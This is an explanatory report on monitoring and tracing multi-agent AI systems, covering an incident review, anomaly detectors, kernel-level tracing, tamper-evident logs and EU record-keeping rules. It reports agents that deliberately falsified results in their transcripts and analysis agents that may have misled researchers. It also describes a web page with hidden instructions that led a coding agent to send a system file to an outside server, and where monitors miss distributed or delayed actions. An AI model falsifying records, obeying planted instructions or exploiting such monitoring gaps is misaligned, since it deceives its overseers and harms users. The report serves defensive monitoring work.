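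The copy of the board doesn't include messages the agents sent elsewhere, though METR believes these were a small minority. Most transcripts are missing short stretches of activity, and at least 96 contain results that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsified results METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Nobody could tell METR why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

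The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The median error in about 139,000 checks was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which could make two agents' actions appear in the wrong order.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so no person could read them all. METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, which cost about $400,000 in model usage. The researchers sometimes took a long time to notice these agents' mistakes, and one agent described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysis agents had misled it on purpose.

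### Detectors that work during a run

METR knew what it was looking for, but a detector has to find abnormal behaviour while the agents are still working, and the form that behaviour will take is usually not known in advance. The detector compares the records of the run with a baseline of normal behaviour and gives each step, agent or run a score.

*MAStitch* (Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) assesses each agent locally and then combines the results into an assessment of the whole group, so that several weak signals can together trigger an alarm. It detected a variety of threats with an average F1 score of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 7.8%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected, and a perfect score is 1.

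Detectors with results like these can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, ten of them go wrong, and a detector with that false positive rate catches nine of the ten. If the rate applies to whole runs, the detector also flags 77 of the 990 normal refunds. Only about one alarm in ten is then genuine, and the F1 score on the shop's own traffic is 0.19. The score is this low because faults are much rarer in the shop's traffic than in most tests.

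*LumiMAS* (2025) reduces this problem with a second stage. It works in three steps:

1. A monitoring layer logs the whole system, including how the agents communicate and operational data.
2. A detector looks for departures from normal behaviour as the records arrive. It uses both the operational data and the text, and needs no calls to a language model.
3. Language-model agents examine the anomalies, sort them by type and look for the cause.

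The classifier in the third step cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average, which would leave the shop with about 31 false alarms a day instead of 77. The classifier was worse at explaining what had happened, and mistook deliberate manipulation for ordinary model error. An operator might therefore learn that something is wrong but send the problem to the wrong team.

Both systems need a baseline of normal behaviour, which is hard to establish for newly created agents. *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (2025) presents MASC, a detector that predicts each step from the earlier ones in the same run and treats a large difference between the prediction and the actual step as a sign of error. When there are few earlier steps, it also relies on a general pattern of normal ones. If MASC flags a step, the system tries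 to correct it before continuing. MASC needs no labelled examples of errors, and it improved the AUROC for finding wrong steps by up to 8.47%.

*SentinelAgent* (2025) instead starts from the system's design. Before any work begins, it reads the agents' roles, tasks and tools, draws a graph of how they connect, and has a language model list the normal and abnormal behaviour to expect from each role. This gives even a new agent a baseline. It could also expose a message between two agents that have no connection in the graph, provided the monitor covers the channel they use. However, the paper demonstrates it in only two case studies, and a list of expected problems will probably miss some unexpected ones.

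### What 25 detectors could find

The developers of these systems chose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on the same data. In the benchmark, specialised agents solve an escape room by choosing the order of the puzzles, reading clues, doing calculations, calling tools and updating the state of the room. A program generates the puzzles and their answers, so it can label each action as right or wrong without human help. The detectors had to find the wrong actions, which made up 19.7% of the 17,180 in the data.

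| What the detector learned from | Best method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Gemma 4, a language model acting as judge | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, which analyses graphs | 0.70 |
| Labels for 5% of the anomalies | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Full labels | XGBoost, a general method for tabular data | 0.88 |

The methods that needed no examples did little better than guessing. The type of method mattered less than the labels. One graph method had the highest score in its group, 0.70, while another in that group scored 0.42. G-Safeguard, which models the interactions between agents, scored 0.83 with full labels, below XGBoost. Language-model judges cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional detectors.

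Even an AUROC of 0.88 is less impressive than it looks, because some types of action fail much more often than others. On average, the agents got 41% of the final updates wrong but only about 1% of the verification steps. If all seven types were equally common, a detector that used only the average failure rate for each type would have an AUROC of about 0.74. XGBoost probably learned some of these differences in failure rate, since its inputs, such as token counts, vary between types of action.

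Planning errors, in which an agent chose the wrong puzzle to work on next, were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across methods. Errors in solving clues were the easiest, but their average was still only 0.64. One judge's AUROC varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model had produced the actions, whereas detectors trained on labels were more stable. An operator who changes the agents' model would therefore need to test an untrained judge again.

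Ma, Hofmann and colleagues also distinguish silent from loud failures. A failure is silent if an action was wrong but the agents still solved the puzzle, and loud if they didn't. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the failures were silent, including every wrong choice of puzzle. The $180 refund would count as loud because the customer got the wrong amount, even though no tool reported an error.

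Detectors without labelled anomalies often identified loud failures less reliably than silent ones. An action can ruin the result and still look plausible by itself, as the $180 did. Detectors trained on labelled examples identified loud failures more reliably than silent ones. There is little public data on such failures outside this benchmark. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, from 2025, built two labelled datasets, but neither is publicly available.

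Most detectors also did worse at the start of a chain of errors than later on. In puzzles with several failed actions, they generally caught the first one slightly less often than the same kind of action when it failed alone, by up to 4 percentage points. They caught errors in the middle of a chain more often, by up to 12 points for detectors with full labels. An alarm is therefore more likely after a wrong result has passed through another step or two, and the flagged step is often not where the errors began. Finding the first error then requires attribution, which is difficult.

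### Which agents belong together

The agents in the escape room belonged to a known team. In a large fleet, an operator may not know which agents to examine together, and checking every combination isn't practical. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If each daily check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, checking every pair would produce about 61 false alarms a day, compared with 2.5 from checking each agent separately. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board form more than 700,000 pairs.

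The operator therefore needs some other reason to connect particular agents. The obvious choice, a trace ID, links agents through calls, but the agents in the July incident were working on separate tasks. A shared channel worked far better, but only once the investigators knew where the messages were. Agents also used the same service for legitimate work, so an operator would have learned very little from a link through the service as a whole.

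Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) that monitors reading one agent's context at a time can miss harm spread over several agents. They also found that linking related contexts helps, although the advantage shrinks as ordinary traffic grows.

Linking records is harder if each team monitors its own agents. Nguyen and colleagues describe customer-support agents that stay within their usual rates, handling 84% of requests alone and passing 13% to technical staff and 3% to billing. A customer with both technical and billing questions can still go back and forth between the specialists. Each handoff is reasonable, and the loop is visible only in a record that follows the customer.

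Similar behaviour doesn't prove that agents are influencing one another. Agents on one team are supposed to read the same files and reach compatible conclusions, so a detector that looks for similarity will flag a lot of ordinary teamwork. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake independently. If forty payments agents start paying wrong amounts on the same morning, one of them may have written a bad rule into a shared file, or all of them may have received a faulty update.

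The operator can tell these explanations apart by checking which agents read the file and when. If only the agents that read it began to fail, and did so afterwards, the file is the more likely cause. The update is more likely if every agent failed from the moment it was made, including those that never opened the file. Vaid could make this comparison because the experiments recorded every agent's neighbours and the code each agent could see.

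## What a good monitoring setup for many agents records, and what it costs

An engineer could have found the cause of the $180 refund in minutes if the record of the order lookup had included which database it used. Nobody can reliably work that out afterwards, so the shop has to record it when the agent acts. Each extra field takes up storage, reduces privacy or adds reviewing time, so the shop also has to decide which questions it wants to be able to answer.

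### One event record for the refund

The table shows what the shop could record for two of the refund's seven operations. The order had reached version 2 that morning, when the shop cancelled the lampshade.

| Field | `get_order` | `pay_refund` | Question that needs the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | records-07 | payments-23 | Which of the forty copies acted? |
| Role, model, prompt version | records, model A, prompt 14 | payments, model A, prompt 9 | Do all agents with this prompt or model have the fault? |
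| Input | order 7731 | order 7731, 180.00 | Did the agent make the mistake or receive it? |
| Output | total 180.00 | payment accepted | What did the next agent have to work with? |
| Parent span | 2 | 6 | Which operation started this one? |
| Message | m1 | m5, which the orchestrator wrote after reading m2 and m4 | How did the $180 reach the payment? |
| Delegation | support manager's | support manager's | On whose authority did the agent act? |
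| Permission used | read orders | refund up to $200 | Which rule allowed this action? |
| Shared data read | order 7731, version 1 | none | Was the information current? |
| Shared data written | none | order 7731, version 2 to 3 | Which later work depends on this change? |

The engineer can start at the payment and follow message m5 back to m2, the records agent's summary, and from there to the lookup. The lookup read version 1 of the order, but the payment replaced version 2, so the lookup used outdated data. The engineer can see this without reading any prompts, and a program could compare the versions before each payment. Steinder and Franke point out that ordinary spans don't record how fresh an agent's data was. This gap matters because a stale memory record at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 18.

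*Agent System Operations* (2026) treats the inputs and outputs of every step as essential because agents generate them during the run. In TraceElephant, the model that diagnosed failures found the decisive step less often without the inputs.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record with eight parts. It keeps the action the model proposed separate from the command that ran. If the payments agent proposed $120 and a faulty wrapper sent $180, only a record with both figures would show that the agent wasn't at fault. Other parts cover the safety rules that checked the action, any human approval, the effects, and the versions of the code. The record omits the model's written reasoning because it differs between providers and raises privacy concerns, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

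Existing tools often don't fill in even the simplest field, the agent's name. According to Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents*, the coding agent Claude Code supplies conversation and tool-call IDs but no agent names, so operators have to add the names themselves. It reports a subagent's type only if the operator turns on an extra setting. Honeycomb's timeline groups all spans without an agent name under "Unknown".

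Good records for each agent can still be hard to combine. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), five agents that analyse monitoring data each write their own log. The agents don't yet pass trace context to one another, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached.

### Three places to capture an event

Wang and colleagues distinguish instrumentation inside an agent's software from interception at a boundary, such as a gateway or a system call, and the two give different views of the agent's activity.

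| Place | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's framework | Agent names, prompts, messages, choice of tool | What a tool does once it starts, such as running a script that opens other files |
| A gateway | Every model or tool call that passes through it, with its delegation | Work on the agent's own machine, and calls that go around the gateway |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The reason for an action, which of several agents in one process took it, and anything on another machine |

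In the refund example, the framework would record `get_order 7731`. If the live database and last night's copy run on separate servers, the operating system's record would also show which server the tool contacted, even if no developer had thought to log it.

Operators can't always choose where to record an agent's activity. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared many agents, including commercial ones such as Codex and Claude Code whose internals couldn't be instrumented. It traced these commercial agents through proxies for model and tool calls and through hooks in the sandbox where they ran. All its tracing methods produced records in the same format, so the agents could be compared directly.

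### Joining what an agent asked for with what the machine did

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine the views without changing the agent's code. Their tool uses eBPF, a technology for running small, checked programs inside the core of the Linux operating system (the kernel). It reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the encryption library still has them in plain text. It also records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and its network connections. It then links the two streams with three kinds of clue:

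1. **Process tree.** If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a script, the script belongs to the agent.
2. **Time.** An action within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply from the model probably follows from that reply.
3. **Matching text.** A filename, address or command in the model's reply may reappear in a system call.

In one test, a web page with hidden instructions tricked a coding agent into sending a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model identified the attack from those. In another test, six coding agents worked on the same project and produced 3,153 merged events. Agents repeatedly waited and retried because others had locked the files they needed. This pattern was visible in the merged events but might not have been in the agents' separate logs. Zheng and colleagues don't measure how often the links are right.

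Linking a command to the wrong process is a serious problem when several agents run at once. If two payments agents on one server start the payment script within the same half second, a tool that picks the nearest match in time may attribute the command to the wrong agent. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) therefore links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and otherwise leaves the link unknown. Its tests showed that this rule can still produce a wrong link if the monitor misses the real process and detects one similar process.

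Delayed effects are also hard to link to the agent that caused them. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromised agent that schedules a malicious script to run every hour. The agent has exited by the time the system's scheduler runs the script, so the script runs outside the agent's process tree and long after AgentSight's time window.

AgentLoupe deals with this by labeling each new prompt and passing the label on to whatever the prompt affects. When the agent writes a file, the kernel-level monitor attaches the label to it, and any process that later opens the file receives the label. Bao and colleagues used these labels to trace the scheduled script back to its prompt, and to trace a harmful command in one session to an instruction file that an agent had written in an earlier session. They haven't yet measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

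This could connect two of the shop's agents that share a notes file on one machine. It wouldn't explain the refund, because an ordinary nightly job made the old copy, and no prompt started that job. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks files and processes in a similar way but isn't designed to recover the prompt behind an action.

### How much monitoring slows agents down

The developers of these tools measured how much longer tasks took with monitoring. For comparison, *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) gives a figure for ordinary OpenTelemetry tracing.

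| Monitoring | Test | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry tracing | Requests to research, coding and other agents | 0.1% |
| AgentSight, its developers' test | Claude Code on three programming tasks | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentSight, AgentLoupe's developers' test | Claude Code on three programming tasks | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | The same three tasks | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Workloads on two types of processor | 0.2% to 3.5% |
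| ExecWeave's portable collector | Repeated file operations and short programs | 62% to 409% |

Differences of a percentage point or two mean little here, because the AgentSight and AgentLoupe tests used only three to five runs per condition. In one task, a reduced version of AgentLoupe even appeared to make the agent 0.1% faster. ExecWeave's test didn't include any time spent waiting for a model, so its overhead would probably be a much smaller share of a typical agent's run time. Its portable collector also checks for running programs only at intervals, so it can miss short-lived ones despite its overhead. *AgentLens* (2026) describes the same gap in periodic measurements and fills it with kernel tracing.

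Google sampled its traces in Dapper partly because recording every web search was slow. An agent's model call takes seconds, while writing a span takes well under a millisecond, so speed is no longer much of a reason to sample. Honeycomb advises customers not to sample agent data.

### From an alarm to a cause

When a metric rises, an engineer has to find a few runs worth reading. Breaking the metric down by group narrows the search, and the engineer then needs example traces from the affected group. OpenTelemetry supports this with exemplars, which can attach a trace ID to some of the measurements behind a metric, so the engineer can go directly from a point on a chart to a run.

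Exemplars help only with failures that a metric counts. To count wrong refunds, the shop would need another check, such as a nightly comparison of refunds with the live orders. That check can produce its own metric and attach the trace IDs of the refunds that don't match.

A failed run is much more informative when compared with successful ones. Suppose the engineer reads 20 wrong refunds and 20 correct ones. All the wrong ones used last night's copy, but so did eight of the correct ones, which were still right because most orders hadn't changed overnight. Using the copy is therefore suspicious but doesn't fully explain the errors. The version numbers identify the cause, because the agent read an outdated version in all 20 wrong refunds and in none of the correct ones.

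If the stored traces contain too few failures, the operator can record more of the suspected agents' tasks. In the fleet of 50 agents, a 10% sample keeps 1,000 traces a day but misses most of the faulty agent's errors. Recording every task that agent runs captures all its errors and raises the daily total to only 1,180 traces. Recording every task for ten agents that share a prompt raises the total to 2,800.

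Fuller recording starts after the alarm, so it misses the runs that caused the alarm. The operator can instead keep complete records of every run for a few days, then delete any that aren't connected to an alarm or complaint. This works for the shop if customers complain within that time.

### Testing the monitoring with a planted fault

An operator can test whether the monitoring works by causing a known fault. The llmmas-otel tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues can do this at chosen points in an existing system:

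| Where | Faults the tool can cause |
|---|---|
| Message between agents | Delay it, drop it, or cut it short |
| Tool call | Delay, missing tool, timeout, malformed result |
| Model call | Delay, rate limit, timeout, network error, malformed reply |

Most of these faults leave an obvious sign, such as an error or a missing message. The list doesn't include the fault in the refund, a valid but outdated number, but a developer could add it because the tool accepts new types of fault.

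The shop could create a test order with a payment account that moves no real money, cancel one item, and force the lookup to use the old copy. It would check whether an alarm went off, how long it took, and whether an engineer who didn't know about the test could trace the problem to the lookup. The shop should also damage the monitoring, for example by removing the trace header from a queued message or switching off one agent's records, to see whether anyone notices.

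The llmmas-otel tool marks the affected span with the type of fault. Users still have to compare a faulty run with a normal one themselves, but the mark makes this easy. The shop must hide the mark from its detectors and from the engineer, or the test won't show whether they can find the fault without it.

A few successes aren't strong evidence that the monitoring works. If it finds all five planted faults, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If it finds 20 out of 20, the rate could still be as low as 86%. These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones, and the shop can't plant faults that nobody has thought of.

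### Logs that an agent can't rewrite

An agent that can edit its own log can hide a mistake. Agents in the July incident falsified some results in their transcripts. The simplest protection is to have a separate program write the log under an account the agents can't use. Even then, an administrator or an intruder may be able to change the log.

A hash chain makes such changes visible because each entry's hash is calculated from its content and the previous entry's hash. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

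| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order 7731`, last night's copy, 180.00 | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Summary to the orchestrator, 180.00 | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | `pay_refund`, 180.00 | 7c02 | e93b |

Suppose someone changes "last night's copy" in entry 1 to "live database". The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, 5d18, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, a41f, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch. To hide the change, the person would also have to recalculate entries 2 and 3.

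Changes to the last entry in a hash chain can go undetected because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught them at every position except the last event. Sealing each batch of 100 events with a combined hash caught them at all ten positions, but only because 10,000 is a multiple of 100, so the last event was already in a sealed batch. In a live log, the newest entry is unprotected until another entry follows it or its batch is sealed.

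Someone who controls the whole log can also recalculate every hash, so the operator has to keep a recent hash somewhere that person can't reach. Wong and Chen give the same warning about their own tool, which by default stores its checksums beside the evidence.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the hashes on a public blockchain, which they estimate costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. The blockchain is for disputes between companies that haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper, for example if the shop and its payment company disagreed about who ordered a refund. Writing an event took about 48 microseconds with the full system, compared with 20 for plain logging.

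None of this proves that the log is complete. If the lookup never reaches the recorder, the log contains only the summary and the payment, and both hashes are still correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals, and that nobody can detect a missing event within a batch from the log alone. The hashes also don't prove that an entry is true, because an intruder who takes over the recorder can write false entries that fit the chain.

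The shop can look for missing entries by comparing its log with an outside record. If the payment provider's statement lists 1,000 refunds and the log contains 998, two refunds bypassed the recorder or their entries were lost. This works for payments, but many actions, such as reading a file, leave no outside record.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, which may be honest but requires readers to trust the crew. A flight recorder is more convincing because another company builds and seals it. As an equivalent, the paper proposes a secure chip that certifies which software wrote the log. The chip could show that the shop's gateway was running the published code, but not that every action passed through the gateway.

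### Storage, privacy and reviewers' time

The XPerf traces, which include what the models read and wrote, averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest was 27 MB. At the average size, a shop with 1,000 refunds a day would store 4.6 GB a day, or about 840 GB in six months. The shop would probably need less, since a refund is shorter than a research or coding task. At 512 bytes per event, the size in Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, the refund's seven events would take up about 3.6 KB, and six months of refunds less than 1 GB.

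Most of the difference comes from the text of prompts and results. Agents often resend the same history with every model call, so an operator can save space by storing each text once and putting only a reference in the span.

That text is also the main privacy risk. Wong and Chen warn that full records can contain source code, passwords and customers' files. Capturing data in the operating system doesn't avoid this risk, because AgentSight and AgentLoupe both read the decrypted conversation with the model. The delegation gateway that Mishra and Sharad propose stores no content, though it can record a resource's type and sensitivity.

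Encryption can limit who reads the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. The operator can also delete a customer's data from a tamper-proof log by destroying the key to that data, which leaves the chain of hashes intact. But each event's key is derived from a key shared by the whole batch, so the operator must also replace or destroy the batch key, which affects the other events in the batch.

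Of everything a monitoring setup requires, reviewers' time may be the hardest to reduce. If the shop's detector raises 77 false alarms and nine real ones a day, and each takes ten minutes to check, reviewers spend more than 14 hours a day checking them. Separate log fields make each check faster. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in simulated logs and searched for the safety check that had examined a destructive command. A text search returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, and a search of the right field returned only that entry. They designed both the logs and the questions, so the gain in a real investigation would probably be smaller.

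### The case for recording less

One argument for logging less is that a company can't leak prompts it never stored. Large logs also tempt people to use customers' data for other purposes, and even a large log may not be enough to diagnose a failure. On this view, a shop that has never investigated a refund has little reason to keep every message its customers send.

But most of the questions about the refund don't require those messages.

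| Question | Smallest useful record | Contains a customer's words? |
|---|---|---|
| Which copy of the agent paid? | Agent instance ID | No |
| Did a message change on the way? | Message ID and a hash at each end | No |
| Was the order current? | Version number | No |
| On whose authority did the agent pay? | Delegation ID | No, but it identifies an employee |
| Why did the orchestrator skip its check? | Its full input and output | Probably |

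A sensible minimum would be to keep the IDs, versions and hashes for every run for months, and the full text for a few days. The shop could keep the text longer for runs that an alarm or complaint concerns. This plan requires the shop to know in advance what it will need to find out. A version number is enough to explain this refund, but the next failure may depend on a sentence in a prompt that the shop deleted a week earlier. Keeping the full text of a small random sample of runs would help with recurring faults but rarely with a one-off fault.

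### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and let the companies that use it monitor its operation. Article 26(6) requires those companies to keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. Providers must also keep any logs that they control.

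These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the postponement covers all the requirements for high-risk systems, so it includes both logging and retention. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

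The shop's refund agents would probably not count as high-risk. For systems that do, aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 refers to the events of an AI system and doesn't mention multiple agents, handoffs or delegations. A company could argue that a log of each agent's inputs and outputs is enough, even if nobody can follow a request from one agent to the next. Article 12 also doesn't explicitly require agents from different companies to use a common identifier.

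*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such logs don't meet Article 12's purpose in high-risk work shared by people and AI systems, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. It proposes a minimum record of the interactions between people and AI systems. No standard or regulator has yet confirmed this interpretation of the law.

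Data protection law also applies to personal data in the logs, under Article 2(7) of the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that stores every prompt to satisfy Article 12 still needs a lawful reason to keep the personal data in them.
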